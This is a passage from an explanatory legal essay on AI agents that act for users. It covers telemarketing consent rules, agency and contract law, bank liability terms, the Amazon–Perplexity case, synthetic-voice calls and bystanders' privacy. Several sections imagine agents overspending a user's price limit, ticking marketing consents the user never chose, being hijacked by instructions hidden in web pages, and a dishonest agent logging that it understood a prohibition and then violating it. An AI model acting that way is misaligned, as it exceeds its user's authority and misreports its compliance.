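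On February 25, 2026, another appeals court applied this decision to a dispute over a pest control company's calls. Radley Bradford gave Sovereign Pest his mobile number when he signed up for its service. The company later made recorded calls to schedule "renewal inspections". Bradford scheduled them and renewed his plan four times, then sued because he had never agreed in writing to marketing calls.

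In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX, Incorporated* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not require written consent, even for telemarketing calls. The court relied on a 1990 legal dictionary, published shortly before Congress passed the Act, which defined express consent as consent given either in speech or in writing. Bradford had given the company his number so that it could reach him, had confirmed that it could call him, and had never limited the calls or asked for them to stop. He had expected only appointment reminders but had not told the company so.

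The ruling on the one-seller rule removed it nationwide. *Bradford* left the FCC's written-consent requirement in the regulations, but courts in the Fifth Circuit now have to accept spoken consent under the TCPA. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent* (2026) lists the states affected as Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Elsewhere, written consent is still required if courts have left the FCC's rule in place, according to JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements*.

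### The FTC's specific seller

The Telemarketing Sales Rule does not depend on the meaning of consent in the TCPA, because the FTC issued it under a different statute, one aimed at deceptive and abusive telemarketing. The rule has required written agreement for prerecorded sales calls since the FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2008).

Under the current text of *Abusive telemarketing acts or practices*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), a seller must get the recipient's signed agreement before making a prerecorded call. The agreement must cover calls "by or on behalf of a specific seller". The seller must first clearly disclose what the agreement is for, and may not make it a condition of buying anything. For calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry, a written agreement must also identify a "specific party".

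According to the FTC's guide for businesses, *Who Must Comply with the Amended TSR?*, the agreement has to identify a single seller and does not extend to its affiliates or marketing partners. The seller also has to get the agreement directly from the person, not through a lead generator. The FTC added the language about third parties around 2023, as MS Law Group's *FTC Lead Generators and Prerecorded Messages* noted at the time.

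Lawyers for the industry dispute both points. TCPAWorld's *FTC Guidance Still Bans Third-Party Lead Generation* (2025), by a lawyer who defends companies in telemarketing cases, warned that the guidance had survived the court's ruling but argued that the rule itself does not expressly require one-to-one consent. An article in the National Law Review criticized the FTC for not linking its position on lead generators to any provision of the rule.

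The text gives the FTC a strong argument against lists that don't identify each seller. "Marketing partners" does not identify a specific seller, and neither does "CAC", an entry on Fluent's list. The argument is weaker against a form that names Bank A and Bank B in large type, since one could read the form as two agreements with one signature.

The ban on lead generators is harder to derive from the rule's text. The rule requires "the seller" to obtain the agreement, but companies usually act through other people. The government made a narrower claim in the Response Tree case. Rothermel and Prapaisilp reported that it alleged the company was neither a seller nor a seller's legal agent, so its web forms could not satisfy the rule. That claim does not rule out a lead generator that acts for a named seller. Such a seller would find it difficult to disown the methods used to collect the consents,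 and the Justice Department treated Citizens Disability as responsible for its contractors' methods.

The FTC's rule also has gaps that the FCC's would not have had. Banks are outside the FTC's jurisdiction, so Bank A and Bank B could make their own calls without the agreement the rule requires, although a call centre they hired could not. Insurance calls may be exempt too, depending on state law. The FTC and state attorneys general can enforce the rule, but people who receive unwanted robocalls usually sue under the TCPA, where the one-seller limit would have helped them most.

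### Forty boxes, one instruction

The Eleventh Circuit rejected the claim that a single tick can never express consent to several companies, and the example of the two banks is enough to refute it. The example does not show that someone who ticked a box beside small grey text agreed to hear from anyone. Consent still has to be voluntary and clear, and the caller still has to prove it. The judges also distinguished presuming consent from finding it, which counts against a caller that presumes consent from a timestamp in a database.

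Consumers lost an easy way to recognize bad consent. Under the one-seller rule, a judge could have rejected a ticked box covering 290 companies because of the number alone. Now the judge has to work out how the page looked on a particular day and what the visitor could have understood, which lead buyers' records often don't show. Congress could restore the simple test by writing it into the TCPA, since the court objected only to the FCC's authority. That would revive the coalition's claim that the rule violated the First Amendment, which the judges did not need to consider.

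An AI agent would make the simple test less useful. Separate boxes protect people because each tick takes a little time and attention, but an agent can tick forty almost as easily as one. Steptoe's *A Cornucopia of Post-Thanksgiving Telemarketing Updates* points out a similar problem in a draft of the FCC's 2023 order, which didn't address whether a website could offer one button that selected every box. An agent told to "accept whatever you need to" could likewise give forty separate consents, each to one named seller, without its user thinking about any of them.

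Conversely, a user could tell the agent, "These three insurers may call me this week about car insurance." That sentence covers three companies, yet it expresses a clearer decision than most ticks on a web form, and the court's reasoning supports treating it as real consent. The same reasoning doesn't support treating an agent's agreement to calls from unnamed "marketing partners" as consent if the user asked only for quotes. No one has clearly stated that the user is willing to receive those calls, unless the agent's own tick counts as the user's statement.

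Neither agency's wording settles whether a user's AI agent can consent for them. The 2012 definition requires the signature of "the person called". The *Mais* case suggests that someone else can sometimes consent for that person, but the person consenting there was his wife, who could understand what she was agreeing to and ask him about it. The FTC insists on getting the agreement directly from the recipient, but it had in mind lead generators, who earn money from each consent they collect. A user's agent is supposed to act for the recipient instead.

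Leaving the marketing box empty would not prevent every call. According to the FTC's guide, a person who inquires about a company's products has an established business relationship with it for three months. During that time the company may make live sales calls even to a number on the Do Not Call Registry, unless the person tells it to stop. In Texas, an insurer might also cite *Bradford* and argue that the agent consented to recorded calls just by entering the user's number. The insurer's case would be weaker than Sovereign Pest's, because Sovereign Pest had years of dealings with its customer. The agent could weaken it further by stating that the number is only for questions about the quote, if the form has space for this.

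## When does an agent's "yes" bind its user?

An insurer that sells a policy to someone's representative needs to know whether it has a contract with the person represented. The common law of agency determines this, and judges developed most of it long before software could act for people. US courts often consult a summary of that law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 2006.

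Suppose the user who wants car insurance for under $1,400 sends a cousin instead of an AI agent. The cousin has actual authority to do whatever he reasonably believes the user wants, based on what the user has told him. This includes steps the errand requires, such as giving the insurer the user's address, even if nobody mentioned them. If he agrees to a suitable policy at $1,390, the user has to pay for it.

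Apparent authority protects the insurer. It applies when the insurer reasonably believes that the cousin may act for the user because of something the user said or did. If the user had phoned the insurer to say "My cousin is handling this" without mentioning the price limit, a policy at $1,450 would also bind the user. The cousin's own assurance that he had permission would not be enough.

A user can approve an unauthorized deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. They can do this by saying so or by acting in a way that only makes sense if they accept the deal, such as filing a claim on an insurance policy the agent bought. The user must know the important facts and accept the whole deal, so they can't keep the insurance and reject the price.

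### A tool, or the company behind it

According to the *Restatement*, only a person can be an agent in this legal sense, and a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. The ordinary tests are therefore hard to apply. Actual authority depends on what the representative reasonably believes, and the law has no way of deciding what a language model believes. Apparent authority requires the insurer to know it is dealing with a representative, but an insurer that receives a completed web form may assume the user typed it. A cousin who overspends may also have to compensate the user, or the insurer if the deal falls through, whereas an AI agent has no money and cannot be sued.

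Treating the agent as a tool can leave the user worse off than sending the cousin would. The user can argue that the cousin had no authority to spend $1,450. If the software is only a tool, its click is the user's own, so the user can't argue that it lacked authority.

Courts could instead treat the company that runs the software as the legal agent. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case that points this way, in which a court let discrimination claims against Workday, a hiring software company, proceed on the theory that its screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers who used it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis the article summarizes, expects courts to ask whether the company or individual that deployed an AI agent authorized its conduct. That question leaves room for argument with consumer products, because the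 user gives the instruction and the company builds and runs the system that interprets it.

Defendants are unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has also taken the position that people and firms remain responsible. Neither the law nor Ferguson's position determines which person or firm should pay when an agent misreads its user.

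### Contracts that nobody read

The main US statute on the subject is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program used to start an action or respond to a message without human review. An AI agent that books or buys without asking fits this definition.

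Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, enacted in Minnesota as *325L.14 Automated Transactions* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and an individual can also form a contract. Other law determines the contract's terms. In New York, the federal E-Sign Act has a similar effect: a court can't reject a contract merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

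Section 14 provides only that a contract "may be formed" by agents without the human's awareness. That rules out the objection that nobody read the terms, but it doesn't cover an agent that broke its instructions. Kadaboina (2026) goes further than this wording in *Anumati*, a proposal for recording consent between agents, and takes the section to mean that such contracts bind the human. The Act's drafters had simpler programs in mind, such as a stockroom system that reorders paper when supplies run low. They also foresaw programs that would act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt.

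Section 10 of the Act, on errors, offers limited help. It is meant for someone who types 110 instead of 11 on a shop's website. That person can cancel if the website gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided they notify the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods and haven't benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

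But the rule covers errors an individual makes when dealing with the other side's software. When an AI agent buys the wrong thing, the error comes from the buyer's own software. Most checkouts also have a page for reviewing the order, which would defeat the claim even if the agent clicked through without reviewing it. The user would then have to rely on the general law of mistake. If only the buyer was mistaken, they usually have to show that the seller knew or should have known about the mistake, or that enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair.

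In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold the cryptocurrency ether at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange where it traded. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to do so, and that the buyers' mistake about the price did not undo the contracts. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the judges asked what its programmer had known. That test was workable because the program followed fixed rules. It is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer decided in advance how the model would respond to a particular insurance quote.

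### Two prices and a checkbox

Assume that the user has let the agent pay without a separate approval for each purchase. (If the user had seen the price on a payment screen and approved it with a fingerprint, there would be little to argue about.)

At $1,390, the contract almost certainly binds the user. The price is within the grant, and under section 14 it doesn't matter that the user never read the policy. A policy that meets the price limit but is otherwise poor is a harder case, such as one with a $5,000 deductible on a car worth $6,000. A cousin would have reason to doubt that the user wanted it, so he might lack actual authority despite the price. But the insurer has the better case, because it received an ordinary application and knows nothing of this. The user's practical remedy is to cancel, which US car insurance generally allows, and lose the premium for the days already covered.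 A mistake in the application could cost the user more. If the agent wrote that the sister had no accidents when she had two, the insurer might treat the answer as the user's and refuse a claim.

The user did not authorize a purchase at $1,450, but the insurer still has two good arguments. It can argue that the agent is a tool, so the user's undisclosed limit is no more relevant than a shopper's private resolution to spend less. It can also argue apparent authority, because the user gave the agent a name, a driving record and a working card and sent it to insurers' websites. A court might hesitate over the second argument if the insurer never realized that an agent was involved, since it then had no belief about the agent's authority. Most courts would probably still hold the user to the contract, but the point is unsettled.

 

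The outcome would change if the insurer could see the limit, for example because the agent had sent it in a signed payment mandate. An insurer that knows about a $1,400 cap can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $1,450. The outcome also depends on how the user responds to the charge. A user who notices it and drives on the policy for two months has probably ratified it, while one who objects the same day has not.

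The partner box differs because the companies that want to rely on the tick took no part in the transaction. If the site refuses to give a quote without the tick, they can argue that ticking the box was necessary to the agent's task and that the agent had actual authority to do it. That argument fails if the box was optional. Apparent authority is also hard to establish, because a "marketing partner" that bought the number has had no contact with the user, and its belief in the user's consent comes from a database record. A partner that calls the user has to prove consent, so it should usually lose, even where the insurer could enforce the policy bought on the same page.

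### Rules that want the person's own choice

Prior express written consent requires the signature of the person called, and a signature requires an intent to sign. The law does not recognize an AI agent as having intent, so a consent box ticked by an agent can only be a signature if the user intended to sign. A user who told the agent to sign up for Insurer A's calls would have that intent, but a user who only asked for three quotes would not.

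The FCC took a similar approach to human intermediaries in a 2014 ruling on GroupMe, a group-messaging service. A group's organizer could pass on members' consent to receive GroupMe's administrative texts, but GroupMe remained liable if the members hadn't actually consented. Marketing calls require more formal consent, but the ruling's reasoning still suits AI agents. An intermediary can convey a person's consent but can't replace it, and the caller bears the risk that the person never gave it.

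EU law produces much the same result. The GDPR defines consent as an indication by which "he or she" agrees, and its preamble says the person should know at least who will use the data and for what purposes. The definition does not expressly stop an adult from using a representative. But if the user must know these things, it is not enough for the agent to have read the whole privacy notice, and ticking a box for unnamed "marketing partners" is not valid consent, whether the user or the agent does it.

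In *Orange Romania* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered contracts in which sales staff had ticked a box recording that the customer agreed to let the phone company keep copies of their identity documents. The customers signed after the box was ticked, but the court held that such a contract could not by itself demonstrate consent. Unlike those staff, a user's agent doesn't work for the company that wants the data, but a box it ticks is still poor evidence of what the user knew.

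Software can communicate a choice that the user has already made. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted that browser settings might do this if they separated the purposes for using data and named the companies involved. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring websites to accept machine-readable signals of consent and refusal for cookies and similar tracking. An agent could send such signals, but a user's instruction to "accept whatever you need to" would not meet the Board's conditions.

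In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said that organizations are responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or deploy. A company's responsibility for its agent does not make a box ticked by that agent count as the user's consent.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase?

A user who can't get out of the contract may try to get the money back through the bank. Regulation E is the federal rule for debit cards and transfers from personal accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by someone the customer gave the card or login to, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, the customer is fully liable if a relative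 or co-worker with that access spends more than the customer allowed.

The $1,450 policy fits this exclusion closely, and the user also benefits from being insured. Arguing that software is not a "person" doesn't help, because the transfer would then seem to come from the customer.

The law defines unauthorized credit card charges separately. A charge is unauthorized only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate with permission to spend $500, and the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held the cardholder liable because he had handed over the card voluntarily. Credit card customers can still dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, which may help someone who sends back a wrong order.

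Panelists discussed these differences in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large US banks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. A New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Bill Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, also wants AI developers to take direct responsibility, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026).

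There is a good case for making an AI agent's provider refund purchases that exceed the user's instructions. The provider can improve the software and normally has the user's instruction on file, so it can distinguish better than the bank between an overspend and a purchase the user regrets. But it would also have a financial interest in deciding that the instruction was ambiguous.

For now, several banks have placed the loss on customers. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24, 2026. According to its summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), is firmer: an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". This applies even if someone manipulated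 the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. Customers could accept these terms without clicking anything, by continuing to use online banking.

Under the May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, customers authorize all actions by their human delegates, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law provides otherwise. But a human delegate has a separate username and password, and the bank may offer tools that restrict what the delegate can do. A customer who gives an AI agent their own login has neither protection.

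Citibank revised its terms to treat AI transactions as approved by the customer, The Korea Daily reported. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments the agents authorize, according to Albu (2026) in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. American Express, by contrast, is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*

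Banks' terms can't take away customers' rights under Regulation E, because the statute behind it invalidates such waivers. The terms therefore matter most where the regulation gives little protection, such as when an agent overspends, or none, such as for business accounts. Manipulated agents are the most likely source of disputes. A customer could say that a thief started the transfer without authority, and the bank could reply that the customer had given the agent access. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (December 2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents were unfair.

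### Anumati and the user's own knowledge

Kadaboina's April 2026 proposal concerns what an agent does when it accepts terms. He once built a system for a consumer technology company that recorded exactly which version of the terms each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records were strong proof of acceptance but no evidence that anyone had understood the terms or kept to them afterwards. Because an agent can read every clause, Kadaboina wants it to provide "proof of adherence" as well as proof of acceptance.

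Under Anumati (Sanskrit for "consent"), a service publishes its terms as separate clauses, each a permission, a prohibition or an obligation. Before using the service, the agent returns a consent record that says, for every clause, whether the agent understood it and whether it disputes it. Before each action, the agent logs which clause applies, whether the action may go ahead and why. If the service changes its terms, or the agent's model or tools change, the agent has to go through the terms again.

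Kadaboina tested this with a marketing agent and a data-analysis service whose terms contained three prohibitions, all of which the agent accepted. When the agent tried to combine customer data for behavioural profiling, its own check stopped the request, but a request for statistical analysis went through. The test shows that the system runs, but it covered only one scenario with a cooperative agent.

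On the insurance site, the agent could accept the terms of use and dispute the clause about marketing partners. The site would then have to block only the functions that depend on that clause. If it blocked quotes, the agent would at least learn that the tick was compulsory and could ask the user what to do.

The word "understood" is the weak point. Kadaboina's comparison of the two kinds of proof lists understanding as "verified", but he acknowledges elsewhere that the agent only attests to it. A dishonest agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then violate it. Even an honest agent might interpret the same clause differently on two occasions, because language models vary in their answers.

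Even a perfect log would show only how the agent read the terms. The log identifies the user but does not record what the user saw, knew or wanted. The agent can refer a decision to someone else. Kadaboina is developing a plain-English version of the log, which might let users check afterwards what their agent accepted.

The agent's record could also be used against the user. The law of agency generally treats a principal as knowing what their agent knows, if it matters to the agent's task. If courts extended that rule to software, an insurer could present the agent's entry for the marketing clause, marked "understood", as evidence against a user who had never heard of the clause.

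## Whose permission does an agent need besides its user's?

Even a user who gives an agent exact instructions can't give permission for everyone else the task involves. An agent shopping for car insurance, for example, uses quote sites that belong to other companies, may have to phone a broker, and enters the driving record of the user's sister. The site owners may not want agents on their sites. The broker may not want calls from a synthetic voice, and US telephone law sometimes requires the broker's consent before such a call. The sister has the weakest protection of the three, even though the driving record is about her.

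### Amazon and Comet

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

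Amazon objected before Comet's release. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay out of the parts of the site that need a login. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called the user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks, sent a cease-and-desist letter on October 31, 2025, and sued a few days later.

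Amazon's suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which people had given a rival social network their Facebook logins. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could still block the rival, and that the rival's access became unauthorized when it ignored a cease-and-desist letter, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The rival needed permission from both the users and Facebook.

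On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney applied that reasoning to Comet. She found that Amazon would probably win because the Assistant entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, that barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon accounts and required the company to delete the customer data they had collected there. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

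On August 4, three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the injunction. They first asked who was accessing the computers, a question the court had not addressed in *Power Ventures*. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), they reasoned that the statute applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity is a legal person, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges therefore concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, "with the help of the Assistant". The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

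The judges also worried that, under Amazon's theory, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy batteries might be guilty of helping Perplexity break into Amazon's computers. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, so courts resolve its ambiguities against liability.

The judges went no further than the question of access, so they did not decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighs a user's permission. They assessed only Amazon's chances of success, so the suit continues. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their warning that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort, the law of civil wrongs. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

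Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 judges. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, it argued that a user may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then picks Amazon, presents the stored login and clicks through the pages. In that case, the user never chose to visit Amazon. The court denied the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

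The decision may not help agents that run somewhere other than the user's own computer. A Dot has its own computer, so a website may be dealing with a machine that OpenAI runs, and the judges left open whether a provider with more control could be the one accessing the site. Two users could give the same instruction for the same account and get different legal results because one agent runs on a laptop and the other in a data centre. That difference has nothing to do with what either user agreed to, though it may be a sensible way to read a hacking statute.

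The footnote about terms of service matters more for ordinary users. If an insurance site's terms forbid AI agents, an agent that ticks "I agree" may immediately put its user in breach of contract. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue users instead of Perplexity. Amazon's terms allow it to close users' accounts, which would be easier than suing them.

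### Should users have a right to delegate?

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that a person entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. The agent exercises the user's existing entitlement rather than claiming its own, much as an assistant might collect a parcel for an employer.

They think websites are wrongly applying rules written for scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, to users' agents. Scrapers mostly did things that no human visitor could do, for the benefit of whoever ran them. A user's agent can be limited to what the user could do by hand. It could compare prices, challenge an unfair charge or manage subscriptions, which would give ordinary people help that the wealthy already buy from brokers and personal assistants.

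Pattison and colleagues argue that agents should disclose their purpose and whom they act for. They also argue that platforms should disclose how they treat agents and restrict them only to prevent concrete harms, using the least restrictive means available. Neither party to the Amazon dispute does well by this standard. Perplexity would not identify the Assistant, and Amazon barred agents from every logged-in page, regardless of how they behaved. The two duties also depend on each other, since an agent has little reason to identify itself to a site that will block it for doing so.

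Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes that courts presume a provider shares its user's authorization, wherever the agent runs, for as long as the agent is carrying out the user's errand. The presumption would end if the provider used the visit for a project of its own. Wu draws on *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, in which a support company used automated tools, against Oracle's terms, to download files for Oracle's customers. The Ninth Circuit held that using a forbidden method did not violate California's computer-access law, because the downloading itself was generally permitted.

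Amazon replied in a public statement about Comet that other intermediaries, such as food delivery apps and online travel agencies, work openly and respect a restaurant's or airline's decision whether to take part. The comparison is fair for a company that builds a business on another company's service, but it fits less well when the customer already has an account and wants help using it.

The security argument is stronger. A hijacked agent still logs in with a genuine password, and the site can see suspicious patterns across millions of accounts, while a user sees only one. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that Amazon's petition called website owners "best positioned" to guard against agents' rogue actions. But the judges found the alleged harm abstract, and Amazon's expert had not fully reproduced the claimed security risks, according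 to HaystackID, a company that manages evidence for lawsuits.

Platforms also have to deal with an agent's mistakes. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's petition, arguing that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions. If the law treats the user as the visitor, a shop that receives forty mistaken orders may have no claim against the company whose software placed them.

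*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) weighs these interests with an economic model of a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each invests before knowing how the others will behave. The user sets up routines, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform pays for fraud detection and secure logins. If the platform can block agents at will, it can wait until the others have invested and then demand a share of the gains, which economists call hold-up. Users and providers who expect hold-up will invest too little.

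An unconditional right to delegate would remove most of that threat but create another problem. Some of the harm from a careless agent, such as leaked data or an overloaded site, falls on the platform and its other customers, so the agent's provider has too little reason to prevent it. Zhang and Xu therefore favour certification. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated. To qualify, the agent would need the user's explicit, revocable authorization and would have to keep auditable records, limit its traffic and collect no more data than necessary.

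Their simulations favour certification, but they use illustrative values and don't estimate the gains on any real platform. The better reason for certification is that platforms have mixed motives. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest product may skip the advertisements, and Amazon has a competing agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' sites. Under a published standard, a platform would have to name the risk it is worried about. But a platform that controlled the standard could still exclude its rivals.

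### When the agent makes a phone call

In January 2024, robocalls with an imitation of President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. The following month, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA. It refused to exempt systems that offer the equivalent of a live agent, so the ruling also covers software that listens and replies.

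Even one call to a mobile phone in an artificial voice needs prior express consent, except in an emergency. The FCC was thinking of scams and mass calling, but the statute has no minimum number of calls. Spoken consent is enough if the call isn't marketing. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, and a court can triple that if the violation was deliberate.

The rules for landlines are looser. The FCC exempts many non-sales calls to homes, though it limits their number, and the ban on artificial voices generally doesn't cover ordinary business lines. Whether a user's agent needs permission from the person it calls therefore depends on the type of phone it reaches.

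| Whom the agent calls in a synthetic voice | Is consent required under the TCPA? |
|---|---|
| An insurer's office, on a landline | Generally not |
| A broker, on a mobile phone | Yes, though advertising the number may count as consent |
| The sister, on her mobile phone | Yes, though giving the user her number may count as consent |
| A neighbour whose mobile number the agent found online | Yes, and the agent probably doesn't have it |

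The uncertain entries depend on a 1992 FCC statement that people who knowingly give out a phone number have in effect invited calls to it, unless they say otherwise. A broker who prints a mobile number on an advertisement plainly wants customers to call. It is less clear whether the broker has also agreed to talk to a customer's software, since nobody had that in mind in 1992. Judges in private lawsuits no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the statute, but they may well reach the same result, because "artificial voice" is a natural description of computer-generated speech.

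It is also unclear who would have to pay. The FCC looks at who took the steps needed to place the call, or was closely enough involved to count as having made it. That could be the user who asked for the call or the company whose system chose and dialled the number. FCC rules also require an artificial-voice message to begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call, so an agent should name its user at the start.

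Sending a text would avoid most of these difficulties, though the broker might find it as unwelcome as the call. A text has no voice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court limited the statute's other main restriction, on automatic dialers, to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An agent that texts one broker about one quote doesn't normally use such equipment.

A petition from the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, would weaken the consent requirement for political calls. Callers could use AI-generated voices to reach mobile phones without prior consent, as long as they made no more than three calls in 30 days and stopped within 10 days of being asked. Rouzer (2026) describes these terms in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the petition. The FCC had asked for public comments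 by late September 2026.

The proposal has a reasonable precedent. The FCC already allows noncommercial robocalls to home landlines without consent, also up to three in 30 days, and a voter who gave up the landline arguably shouldn't be harder to reach. But the Center points out that many committees, campaigns and non-profits could each make their own calls. Fifty of them could call the same person 150 times in 30 days within the limit. Ten more days of calls after a request to stop is also a long time just before an election.

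The Center also objects that chatbots tend to invent facts and flatter people, which could mislead voters and push them toward extremism. This worry is reasonable for calls in which the software generates its own replies, but it doesn't apply to a fixed script read in a synthetic voice.

The petition wouldn't cover an agent that phones a broker about insurance. But it would replace permission in advance with a right to object afterwards, and the person called would have to object to each organization separately. That is a poor exchange when software can make the calls so cheaply.

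### The people in the user's inbox

Facebook once let people share their friends' data with outside apps. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz whose data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and Facebook later estimated that the quiz had exposed the data of up to 87 million people. However carefully the people who installed it read the permission screen, they could not consent on their friends' behalf.

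An AI agent with access to a user's inbox, photo library or calendar can also see information about other people. A friend's email may mention a diagnosis, and a calendar entry may show that a colleague is seeing a divorce lawyer. A person who consents gives up a claim of their own, so the user cannot give up the friend's claim or the colleague's.

An agent doesn't necessarily need permission from everyone it reads about. People who write to a busy executive know that an assistant may open the message, and nobody thinks the assistant should ask them first. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why. She argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. An agent that reads a friend's email to put a dinner in the calendar acts much like the assistant. If its provider keeps the email to train a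 model, or the agent repeats a diagnosis from the email to an insurer, the information has gone somewhere the friend had no reason to expect.

US wiretapping law covers some of these cases. Federal law generally permits intercepting a communication if one party agrees, while California often requires everyone's agreement. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit over Google's scanning of Gmail messages proceed, rejecting the argument that people without Gmail accounts had consented simply by writing to people who had them.

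California's courts disagree about how to treat companies that handle a conversation for one of the parties. Wu notes that one court treated such a company as an extension of its customer because it didn't use the conversation for its own purposes, while another asked whether it could. Most AI providers would have trouble with the second test because they could use the messages that pass through their systems to improve their models, even if they promise not to.

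European regulators have dealt with a closely related problem in payment apps. When a user lets an app read their bank transactions, the app also sees the names of people who sent or received money. The European Data Protection Board called these people "silent parties" in its 2020 guidelines. It reasoned that an app can't lawfully rely on their consent, because it would have to process their data to ask for it. The app may instead have a legitimate interest, a separate legal ground under the GDPR, in providing the service its user requested. The app generally may not reuse the silent parties' data for anything else.

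That approach suits AI agents fairly well. It would let an agent read the friend's message to arrange dinner, but would not let the agent's provider build a profile of the friend. The diagnosis is a harder case because the GDPR gives health information extra protection, and a legitimate interest is not enough to justify using it. The GDPR largely exempts the user's own household activities, but not the agent's provider.

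*Collective Privacy Management in Social Networks* (Squicciarini, Shehab and Paci, 2009) proposes a way for the people in a shared photo to choose its privacy setting together, as co-owners. Each person states how much they value each setting, in credits earned on the site, and the setting with the highest total wins. Anyone whose bid changes the outcome pays credits equal to the others' loss, which discourages people from exaggerating.

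Asking everyone for permission could work for four friends in a photo on one website. But an inbox may contain messages from thousands of people, most of whom have no account with the agent's provider and would not welcome a request for each email. Giving every sender a veto would also be unfair to the user. A blind person who relies on an agent to read their mail shouldn't need permission from everyone who writes to them.

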